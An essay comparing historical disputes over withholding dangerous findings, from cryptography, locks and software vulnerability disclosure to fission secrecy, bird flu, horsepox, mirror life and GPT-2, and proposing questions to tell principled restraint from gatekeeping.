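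Hellman had predicted that need in 1977. A 1982 academic review, cited in the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), concluded that "security through secrecy" would eventually weaken the country by discouraging science. Overall, the academics were right to publish, but the NSA's worry was reasonable. It escaped much of the damage because people were slow to use the new methods, and neither side could count on that.

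The curse only partly fits this dispute. Inman said the government had already examined every idea the academics had published, usually some years earlier. Someone applying the curse might count those government cryptographers as peers who had considered publication and decided against it. But they were legally required to keep quiet, and protecting banks was not their job, so their silence was poor evidence that publication would do harm.

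Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that at the height of the dispute he stopped asking what was right and followed his ego. He said he would still have done most of what he did, but he thought "it could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

### Locks

Lockmakers had argued about disclosure more than a century earlier. At London's Great Exhibition of 1851, the American Alfred Hobbs opened two locks that the British public thought unpickable. Most observers believed he had fairly opened Chubb's "detector" lock in under half an hour, though Chubb disputed this. Bramah had displayed the other lock in its shop window for decades, offering 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Hobbs took 51 hours to open it, spread over 16 days according to the Linda Hall Library.

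Bramah had invited Hobbs's attempt on the lock. The request for restraint came from others, whom Hobbs called well-meaning, who thought that discussing a lock's weaknesses in public would teach dishonesty. Blaze's *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?* quotes Hobbs's reply from an 1853 book. Hobbs wrote that thieves "know already much more than we can teach them", so silence mainly keeps honest owners ignorant.

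Hobbs's argument was sound for flaws that thieves already knew about, but it was weaker for Bramah's lock, since few burglars could spend 51 hours picking it. He also had a commercial interest, because he represented a rival lockmaker. In *Spectacles of Security*, Churchill (2015) found that such contests improved locks less than many people had hoped. Old-fashioned locks remained common because they cost so much less. In 1854 Chubb's foreman publicly picked one of Hobbs's locks. Hobbs replied that it was a cheap model and that he had already disclosed and corrected the flaw.

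In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to make a master key for a whole building from one ordinary key and the lock it opens. *Keep it secret, stupid!* (Blaze, 2003) describes the angry letters he received from locksmiths. Most said both that everyone knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish, and a few added that it couldn't work. The locksmiths' trade magazine ran editorials against him every month, and he received death threats.

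The first two complaints can both be true if "everyone" means locksmiths and burglars. In that case, secrecy mainly kept the method from customers. Blaze had heard that the industry had known of the flaw for over half a century without warning customers, and Schneier says in *Locks and Full Disclosure* that locksmiths and criminals had known for over a century. Designs that resisted the attack existed, but they sold badly because buyers didn't know why they might want them. Meanwhile, locksmiths avoided complaints about systems they had already installed.

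The locksmiths did have a practical argument. Software companies can distribute a repair, but somebody has to replace a lock by hand, so publishing the flaw exposed buildings that would remain vulnerable for years. In a later thread, Blaze conceded that keeping quiet to avoid the expense of replacing locks "kind of worked" for about a century, though he still rejected it. Cohen (2003), in *Keep it secret, stupid!*, reasonably asked whether Blaze had consulted a single locksmith, and whether he knew what safer locks would cost or how burglars usually got in. Publication let owners choose for themselves, but it is hard to say whether it made buildings safer, because Blaze gives no figures for burglaries with copied master keys before or after his paper.

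### Worms and deadlines

Software makers have a stronger reason to ask for silence, because a short delay may give them enough time to repair the flaw. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response team, wrote *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, which attacked the practice of publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. Culp (2001) blamed five recent worms, programs that spread from computer to computer, for billions of dollars of damage. All five exploited flaws for which such instructions were public, and some copied the published code and file names.

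That is good evidence that the instructions helped the people who wrote the worms. Culp argued that administrators didn't need the instructions, just as nobody needs to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin. He asked researchers to report flaws privately, wait for the repair and then publish enough for users to protect themselves. His evidence doesn't fully support waiting, because software makers had released repairs before each of these worms appeared, in some cases a year before, and few users had installed them. He was really objecting to publishing attack code at any time, even after a repair.

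Microsoft also stood to benefit from silence, which would spare it embarrassment and pressure to act. A company can keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never repairing it if researchers always wait for a repair before publishing. But if researchers never wait, the most impatient person who finds a flaw decides for every user when it becomes public.

Researchers had already found a compromise. According to Dark Reading's *Coordinated disclosure bug bounties help speed patches*, Jeff Forristal, who called himself Rain Forest Puppy, drafted a policy in 2000 under which a researcher tells the software maker about a flaw first. If the maker stops giving updates or doesn't fix the flaw within a reasonable time, the researcher may publish alone. Later versions of coordinated disclosure often set a fixed deadline. The maker gets time to act but can't block publication permanently. Neither the NSA's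 secrecy orders nor the locksmiths' silence had an end date.

### How disclosure affects repairs

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested whether publicly disclosing a flaw makes software companies fix it faster. Disclosure made them 137% more likely to release a patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers of open-source software released patches faster than others, and companies patched serious flaws sooner. They responded more slowly to flaws that had not gone through CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates such reports, so a trusted intermediary may help in addition to the threat of disclosure.

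The Shape of Code (2016) plotted the same team's data, from 2001 to 2003, and found that simple curves did not match the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. Such curves can mislead if researchers tend to report the worst flaws privately, because companies will repair those faster anyway. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to treat 29 days as a constant, especially for today's software.

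Even if the figure is right, it doesn't justify publishing immediately. If a company would take 60 days to repair a flaw it learned of privately, and 31 days after a public announcement, publication would nearly halve the dangerous period. But users would be worse off on balance if publication more than doubled the number of attackers who can use the flaw, and public instructions for exploiting it can easily do that. A deadline pressures the company without exposing users, provided that the company meets it.

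Later research also supports waiting. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had used. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that attackers got a head start when attack code appeared before a patch, and that the early code did not make companies repair their systems more urgently. This is compatible with the findings of Arora and colleagues, because they measured how quickly makers write patches, while this study looked at the businesses that have to install them. But the sample included only exploited flaws, so it leaves out every disclosure that did no damage.

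### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The strongest recent case for restraint concerns PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Researchers using AI tools had found two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. PHP's developers scheduled emergency repairs for 21 October, but word leaked first. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reports from that day, when sites were taken offline as a precaution and administrators shared temporary measures. One PHP developer, who commented "I sadly know too much," said that only the patch would work.

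Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon's decoy systems recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches were released. Mass activity began shortly after the release. The first attacker may have heard a leak or found the flaws independently. If the attacker found them independently, keeping them secret for longer would not have helped.

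Secrets of this kind leak easily because many people have to share them. If 20 people know about a flaw and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak is 33%. With 50 people, it is 64%. Yet telling fewer people leaves more sites unprepared when the patch arrives. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that on the day of the PHP patch, operators still had to work out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the update and whether it had installed.

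The episode also supports deadlines. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reported that a small team of PHP's maintainers had known of the bug long before the emergency, though they may not have realised how dangerous it was. If an outside researcher had reported it to them with a deadline, they would have had a strong reason to investigate, and they could have fixed it before anyone was attacked.

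Accounts of the damage differ. In early November Ferreira described the attacks as ravaging servers, but in December Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because the alarm itself made people install the patches.

### Deadlines when AI finds the flaws

While a company fixes a flaw before a disclosure deadline, someone else may find the flaw in time to exploit it, and AI tools increase that risk. Suppose others find flaws at a constant rate, as Commey's model of withheld AI systems assumes attackers find substitutes. If the average wait is two years, the risk over a 90-day deadline is 12%. If AI tools shorten the average to three months, the risk rises to 63%, and the company would have to fix the flaw in about 11 days to keep it at 12%. The average waits are invented, but they show why a deadline that suited human researchers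 may now be too long. For the same reason, one researcher's silence protects users less when anyone with the same model could soon find the flaw.

Researchers still have reason not to publish immediately, because AI can also help an attacker turn a vague rumour into working code, or compare old and new versions of a program to see what a patch repaired. This makes the days around a patch's release more dangerous and strengthens Culp's case for leaving out instructions for exploiting a flaw. AI can help write repairs too, but a small volunteer team may still struggle to check dozens of urgent reports in 11 days.

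The best deadline depends on how quickly someone can write a repair and how quickly people can install it. A company that updates its own servers automatically could reasonably accept a few days. Software that thousands of separate administrators have to update needs longer, or advance notice to the largest operators, like the head start Anthropic gave selected defenders with Mythos Preview. A software maker that asks for more time should be able to say what it will do with the extra days, and should accept a date after which the researcher may publish without its consent.

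## Nuclear physics and biology

Physicists and biologists have had stronger reasons than programmers to keep quiet about dangerous findings, and some have tried to. A software company can repair a flaw after somebody publishes it, but there is no similar fix for a published bomb design, and a virus that spreads between people may be impossible to contain once released.

### Szilard's request

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, those could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, perhaps an explosive one. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions for more than five years. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs from letters and interviews how Szilard tried to stop physicists outside the dictatorships from publishing on the subject.

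Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by preparing for it. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that secrecy might become necessary, and that he would send a cable if it was agreed on. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French team assumed the idea had been dropped and published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

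By then German troops had marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he said he would accept the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. He kept his opinion but gave up acting on it, which is almost exactly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. On 31 March Szilard and a friend cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Laboratories would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Two leading British physicists promised support and a group in Washington agreed to cooperate. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that a bomb was feasible or that the secret could be kept.

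Joliot-Curie replied that the plan was reasonable but too late. His team then published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and the Columbia group gave up on the plan. According to Weart, the French estimate prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

The French believed in open science and thought nuclear power stations would come much sooner than bombs. They also feared that if others published first, they would struggle to fund their work. And they doubted that everyone would keep a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible coming from Fermi or Bohr. Critics of the curse usually describe established people restraining outsiders, but here a man with no job asked for restraint and a Nobel laureate with his own laboratory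 refused.

The French also thought that scientists everywhere were working on the same measurement, when only Columbia was. In the model, believing that many others could act is a reason for more restraint, but in a race for priority it encourages people to publish sooner, because someone who expects a rival to publish anyway sees only the credit he would lose by waiting. Szilard's second plan protected the credit, but it couldn't make the French trust laboratories they had not heard from.

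### The graphite measurements

Szilard kept pressing for secrecy after war broke out. The American government declined to impose it, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. In early 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how a nuclear reactor might work.

That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, looked cheap and promising. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper, but he complied after George Pegram, a senior colleague, sided with Szilard. By the summer Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had set up a committee of physicists to screen American papers on fission. The committee cleared harmless papers for publication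 and circulated the rest privately. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates.

Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite in January 1941 and judged it unsuitable. Germany relied instead on heavy water, which it never had enough of. *Piles of piles* (2020) agrees that Bothe's result had profound consequences for the German programme.

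Park, Herzele and Koeth reject much of this story in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They give absorption in millibarns, and a lower number is better for a reactor. Fermi's secret figure for carbon was 3.0. Bothe got 7.5, close to the maximum of 7.8 that a colleague had calculated a reactor could tolerate. Fermi's figure is near the modern value of about 3.2 for pure carbon, but he had tested impure commercial graphite, which should have given a noticeably higher figure. Park and colleagues think he got 3.0 through errors in his method. The figure was also not much of a secret, since Werner Heisenberg had predicted 3.0 for the German army in 1939.

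Germany's real difficulty was boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Bothe's graphite contained more boron than any Fermi considered. Another German physicist detected the boron within months. An army review in February 1942 acknowledged the impurities but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. The Americans succeeded after finding unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940 and needed the coke it had for steel.

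Fermi's silence therefore probably mattered less than the legend suggests, though a published measurement that contradicted Bothe's could have led the Germans to look for impurities sooner. Secrecy may also have hindered the British. Weart notes that they, too, regarded carbon as an unlikely choice, and that Fermi's figure could have changed the direction of their work.

Bostrom and colleagues offer Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, as a possible example of the curse. In 1939 he realised that fission could lead to an enormous explosion and, without being asked, vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in his colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues write that he "unilaterally triggered the United Kingdom's atomic bomb project". That overstates his role. The neutron results had been in print since the spring, and Weart describes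 another physicist, George Thomson, warning the British government and starting experiments because of them. Rotblat later left the American bomb project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. His case is hard for any rule about restraint, because he held back at first and changed his mind for a reason that most of his colleagues would have accepted.

### The hydrogen bomb in a magazine

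After the war, governments took over guarding the secrets that physicists had once guarded themselves. In March 1979 the American government asked a court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified papers. The government argued that public facts could become secret when someone combined them, and that the article also contained core information nobody had published. The magazine said that any diligent person could find it all, and that Americans needed it to debate nuclear policy.

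In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren sided with the government. He didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys. One of his examples came from the 1930s, when French physicists overlooked a simple feature of chain reactions and nobody noticed for about a year. He also relied on the "disparity of risk", reasoning that wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which people can restore, while wrongly allowing it could help bring about a nuclear war.

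Nuclear war would be far worse than a wrongful ban, but whether that justifies a ban also depends on how much the ban lowers the chance of war. If nuclear war is a million times worse, a ban is justified when it lowers that chance by more than one in a million. Warren never estimated how much his order would lower it, and without such an estimate the same argument would justify suppressing almost anything about nuclear weapons.

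Other people were also finding the information. In a 1979 recording from MPR, the Minnesota public radio network, the magazine's editor described a Milwaukee reporter who had written a similar article after a week in public libraries. The court order barred the editor from saying whether that article was accurate. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the order, he replied in a classified opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read. According to *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, an encyclopaedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU), a private citizen named Charles Hansen then set out the secret in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper printed it. The government gave up, an appeals court cancelled the order, and *The Progressive* published its article in November.

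The order delayed the article by about eight months, and the lawsuit probably drew far more attention to the secret than a small magazine could have. Whether publication helped any country build a bomb is still unclear. Bostrom and colleagues wrote 37 years later that it was perhaps too soon to say whether the magazine had been wrong.

Warren was impressed by a brief in which the Federation of American Scientists urged the two sides to settle out of court. The federation predicted that other technologies would raise the same conflict between danger and public debate, and named recombinant DNA as a possible example.

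### Recombinant DNA and bird flu

Biologists had already faced that conflict. In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that bacteria carrying recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms, might spread disease. In mid-1974, leading American researchers called for a halt to the experiments that worried them most. The halt lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, mainly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a model of how a group can lift the curse by creating its own procedure.

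Critics objected to who had made the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The rules also came from people who wanted to do the research. The organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety and left out ethics and biological weapons. Self-regulation also weakened the case for a law. Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s and passed none.

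In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to review it. After several months the panel let the research go ahead with a few extra precautions. This suggests that informed members of the public might well have accepted the Asilomar scientists' conclusion had they been consulted, although one liberal university town is a small sample.

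The 2011 dispute over H5N1 bird flu concerned publication as well as experiments. The virus kills many of the people it infects but rarely passes between them. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets. That December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. In March the board reversed itself after seeing revised papers, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full, and the pause lasted about a year.

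Armstrong writes that this research could cause a disaster if the virus escaped from a laboratory or if somebody used the published methods to make a weapon. Cutting details from a paper addresses only misuse, and pausing experiments mainly addresses escape. The board's reversal therefore had little bearing on whether the work should continue, and the researchers themselves decided when to resume it. By voting, the board at least avoided both the curse and its mirror image.

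### Horsepox

David Evans, a Canadian virologist, and his team recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. The work reportedly cost about $100,000, and the journal *PLOS One* published the techniques in January 2018. Smallpox itself officially survives in only two laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) argued that the techniques could be used directly to recreate smallpox.

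According to a case study from Pandora Report (2024), the researchers said they wanted to show that such a synthesis was possible, to develop a virus that attacks cancer cells, and to create a candidate smallpox vaccine. Tonix Pharmaceuticals paid for the work, and KPBS (2018) reports that Tonix executive Seth Lederman hoped for a vaccine safer than existing ones. The first aim is the most troubling, because knowing that the method works would also help someone who wants to make smallpox.

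Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether synthesizing horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 pursues research that ought to be left alone. If each of 100 scientists has an independent 1% chance of doing so, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If only ten have the skill and equipment, the chance is 10%, so the risk depends heavily on the number of capable laboratories. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, thought the work was technically difficult and would remain so after publication. This is somewhat reassuring about small terrorist groups, but less so about governments.

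The case fits the curse in that Evans's team needed no agreement from other virologists. But other virologists may have left horsepox alone because it didn't interest them, in which case their inaction is poor evidence that they thought the work dangerous. Tonix also had a commercial motive, so its role can't be explained simply as an honest mistake about the common good. DiEuliis and colleagues point out that a successful vaccine could qualify for government incentives.

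Koblentz criticizes the experiment more directly in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, which found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker. If he is right, the benefit was too small to justify even a small risk, however many laboratories had considered the experiment. His argument is about this particular experiment, so the researchers could answer it with evidence about the vaccine.

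Publication may also have made the next step easier. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to notice.

### Mirror life

Biologists have tried to agree about mirror life before anybody is able to create it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators might then fail to stop it, and it could spread through people, crops and wildlife. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) say in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

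In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), several of the researchers who now oppose this work had once tried to make such bacteria themselves. Their warning is more credible because they gave up their own work. In February 2025, after another meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that opposed creating mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks.

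Giving up mirror bacteria would sacrifice less than in most disputes over research, because few people see much use for them. Mirror versions of single molecules could make useful drugs, since they seem to last longer in the body. It is hard to decide how far research toward a whole bacterium should go. BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* reports disagreement over mirror ribosomes, which would assemble a mirror cell's proteins. Some researchers want them for making drugs, and others think they would bring mirror life closer for little benefit.

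Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote a later warning, argues for stopping well short of a living cell, because a line just before the disaster leaves no room for error. The arithmetic of the curse supports him. Suppose making a mirror bacterium is worth −2.5, and laboratories estimate that value with the usual normally distributed errors. If five laboratories can make one, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 3%. If better tools raise the number of laboratories to 200, the chance is 71%. Keeping the last few steps difficult may therefore protect people better than asking 200 laboratories to show restraint. Oehm co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, so a line that permits them suits his business, though it also follows from his account of the risks.

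David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that the danger is so great. He says that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. He told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI 2025) that the warning was based on too shallow an analysis of how the immune system might respond. Researchers can test much of this without making a mirror bacterium, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such work. If Perrin is right, the results could justify relaxing the restraint.

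Nobody has turned the agreement into a binding rule. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and that the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady was disappointed when major scientific bodies didn't adopt one immediately. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, preferred a few narrow red lines to a sweeping framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Narrow lines would restrict less ordinary research, so they would be harder to use as a general means of control.

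### How the cases compare

| Case | What nobody could undo | Who had a say | Who had an interest | When restraint would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939–40 | Rivals' knowledge | Physicists outside the dictatorships | The French in being first; the Allies in secrecy | No fixed date |
| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | Other countries' knowledge | A judge, after hearing experts | The magazine in publishing; officials in secrecy | No fixed date |
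| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | The spread of an escaped organism | Mainly biologists | Biologists in writing their own rules | After a planned meeting |
| Bird flu, 2011–13 | An outbreak, or knowledge of the method | An advisory board and flu researchers | Flu researchers in resuming work | After 60 days, later extended |
| Horsepox, 2018 | Knowledge of the method | The researchers, their funder and a journal | The funder in a new vaccine | Nobody agreed to any |
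| Mirror life, 2024 onwards | The spread of an escaped organism | Scientists, funders and policymakers | Makers of mirror molecules in a line that spares them | If research shows it is safe |

Restraint served both safety and someone's interests in nearly all of these cases. In 1940 the two mostly coincided, because the physicists who kept the secrets feared Hitler and lost credit by staying silent. They diverged most in the *Progressive* case, where officials were defending secrets that were already leaking, as well as their own authority to decide what the public could read. Asilomar fell in between, because the biologists took sincere precautions that slowed their own work but also kept control of the decision.

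A fixed deadline works for software because a company can use the time to write a patch. Time alone doesn't make a bomb design or a dangerous virus safer. The condition in the mirror life statement suits a permanent danger better, but somebody has to judge when the evidence is convincing, and the statement doesn't say who. Asilomar avoided that problem by scheduling a meeting to decide whether the halt should continue.

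These cases are also a biased sample. Physicists remember the graphite secret because Germany failed to build a bomb, and biologists remember Asilomar because recombinant DNA turned out to be far safer than they had feared. When a scientist quietly drops an experiment, there is seldom any record of it, whether the experiment was dangerous or was useful and dropped for no good reason.

The absence of a disaster is weak evidence too. Suppose that publishing the hydrogen bomb article added 0.1% a year to the chance of a nuclear war. That would be a terrible risk for one magazine article to create, but there would still be about a 95% chance that it caused no war in the 47 years since. Someone who thinks the article was harmless and someone who thinks it was reckless would both have expected no nuclear war so far.

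## How to tell principled restraint from gatekeeping

A scientist who is warned about the curse has to decide whether to heed the warning before anyone knows how her plan will turn out. Even the outcome may not show whether the warning was principled or gatekeeping, but she can examine the warning itself.

### Seven questions

Anyone who cites the curse against a plan should be able to answer these questions.

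1. Could any one of several people cause the harm alone, and would it be hard to undo? The curse arises only when one optimist out of several is enough, and it matters most when nobody can correct the mistake. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, reversible steps can also be costly, because people waste effort undoing them and may end up in a tug-of-war. But a trial that someone can stop usually needs much less caution.
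2. What exactly would go wrong? A warning that mentions only the curse applies equally to good plans and bad ones. If the objector names a harm, the author can look for evidence of it or change the plan to avoid it.
3. Did the objectors judge separately? Ten advisers who tend to make the same mistakes may be worth little more than one. People who kept quiet out of fear, or who never considered the plan, add little or nothing to the case against it.
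4. Have the objectors counted everyone affected, including those who would lose by waiting? In the model, everyone estimates a plan's value to the common good. Someone who counts the risk to his field's reputation but ignores the patients a discovery might help is estimating something else, and collecting more opinions like his won't correct the omission.
5. Would the objector accept the same rule? If he tells the author to worry that she is the most optimistic person in the group, he should worry that he is the most pessimistic. He should also follow the rule when he wants to act.
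6. Does the objector gain from delay? If he would have opposed a good plan too, his opposition is weaker evidence against this one.
7. How can the plan win approval, when does the restraint end, and who hears an appeal? Waiting helps only if people can learn or prepare something in the meantime. An end date also moves the burden of argument, because the objector then has to justify any further delay.

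The answers matter in different ways, so adding them up would be a mistake. If the plan fails the first test because nobody else could carry it out, the curse is no reason to stop, though the plan may still be a bad idea. The other answers mostly affect how much weight an objection deserves. Strong evidence of a specific, serious harm can be decisive even if it comes from a jealous rival who offers no way to appeal.

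### Soundness, sincerity and effects

An argument for restraint can be sound even if the person making it is insincere, and following it can do harm even if it is sound and the person means well. People on both sides of these disputes often fail to distinguish the argument's soundness, the person's sincerity, and the effects of following the argument.

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, many academics said its only reason was publicity, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. Even if they were right, GPT-2 could still have been dangerous. But motive does affect how much to trust an objection given without reasons. Suppose good and harmful plans are equally common, and a neutral reviewer objects to 84% of the harmful ones and 16% of the good ones. His objection raises the chance that a plan is harmful from 50% to 84%. If he profits from delay, and so also objects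 to half of the plans he would otherwise have let through, his objection raises the chance only to 61%. If he objects to everything, it stays at 50%. So a bad motive can make an objection worthless as evidence, but it can't make it evidence that the plan is safe. A bad motive also doesn't weaken reasons that other people can check for themselves.

Sincerity does not excuse a biased procedure. If any one of ten senior people can veto a paper, they will block too many good ones even when all ten want what is best for everyone. Someone who defends the unilateralist's curse argument should readily accept this, since the original argument is about sincere people whose way of deciding as a group leads to bad decisions.

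Whether restraint does any good depends on what other people do. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* mentions that Hugging Face also decided not to release the large version of GPT-2. The two students who released their own copy made that restraint much less useful, whatever its merits. Timing also matters. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, pointed out that anyone could by then train a similar model for around $20. He was discussing an essay by Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and had come to think that people who are right about a future danger may still have little chance of predicting when it will arrive. A sincere, well-argued warning that comes too early can make people less willing to listen to the next one.

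### Four cases

The table applies the questions to the arguments against releasing Leahy's copy of GPT-2, a possible objection to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, a software maker's request that a researcher delay publishing a flaw, and the biologists' halt before Asilomar.

| Question | Leahy's GPT-2 copy | OpenAI grant | Software flaws | Asilomar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could any one of several people do lasting harm? | Yes in principle, but the copy was weak | No, hardly anyone else could get the board seat | Yes | Yes, if an organism escaped |
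| What harm? | Spam, fake news and a bad precedent | Faster AI development | Attacks before a repair | Disease from two kinds of experiment |
| Separate judgements? | Partly | Doubtful | Only with an outside coordinator | Partly |
| Were those affected counted? | Anyone could write to Leahy | Only AI labs, safety groups and advisers had a say | Users, indirectly | Mainly biologists had a say |
| Same rule for the objector? | Yes, OpenAI withheld its own model | Untested | Yes, if there is a deadline | Yes, the organisers stopped too |
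| Gain from delay? | OpenAI kept control of GPT-2 | None obvious | The maker avoids embarrassment | Possibly, through a patent |
| Approval, end date or appeal? | No fixed date | Yearly reviews and a three-year term | A deadline and a coordinator | A planned meeting |

Leahy announced a release date and asked anyone who disagreed to persuade him first, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post that collects his statements. OpenAI had an interest in his silence, but an hour's conversation with three of its researchers left him unconvinced. He gave up the plan after talking to Buck Shlegeris, who was then at MIRI and had no model of his own to protect.

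One commenter thought Leahy should have emailed OpenAI privately instead of "issuing a public ultimatum". But Shlegeris confirmed that he wouldn't have talked to Leahy if Leahy hadn't gone public. It is hard to blame an unknown student for announcing a plan publicly if nobody would have discussed it with him otherwise.

The curse was not a good reason to refuse the OpenAI grant, because Open Philanthropy was almost the only body that could have made the deal. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* wondered whether OpenAI would have got far enough without the grant to win $1 billion from Microsoft. If not, the grant may have mattered a great deal, but it still wouldn't be a case of the curse. The grant does badly on independent judgement, however, because of the personal ties to Open Philanthropy's advisers and because Open Philanthropy let OpenAI's staff review its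 explanation before publishing it.

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a fuller one after three years, to check whether its partnership with OpenAI had made any concrete difference to what OpenAI did. That was a good question, and the reviews could have prevented a second bad grant. But they could not have undone any harm from the first, and Open Philanthropy would have been judging its own decision.

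Coordinated disclosure does best, largely because it doesn't rely on anyone's good motives. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims, from 1 January 2027, to tell defenders about serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or once a fix is out if that is sooner. The previous limit was 90 days. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is seven days. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic plans to take the report to an outside coordinator. Once a fix exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details.

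A short disclosure deadline stops a company from burying a flaw, but it may expire before a few volunteers can write a fix. Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. It has a separate policy for flaws that outsiders find in its own systems, and readers can compare the two to see whether it accepts its own rule.

Asilomar is the most mixed of the four. The biologists' 1974 letter was specific. According to *Trust in Science*, they asked for a temporary ban on two types of experiment: one involving genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and one involving DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), the government rules that followed in 1976 also loosened as the feared dangers failed to appear.

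But restraint hurt some scientists more than others. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's Stanford laboratory, planned in 1971 to put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria. Other scientists were alarmed, and she never carried out the experiment. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, put animal genes into bacteria with two senior scientists, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the halt, and Berg, who helped organise Asilomar, knew about the plan. Cohen and Boyer, not Mertz, got the credit as inventors.

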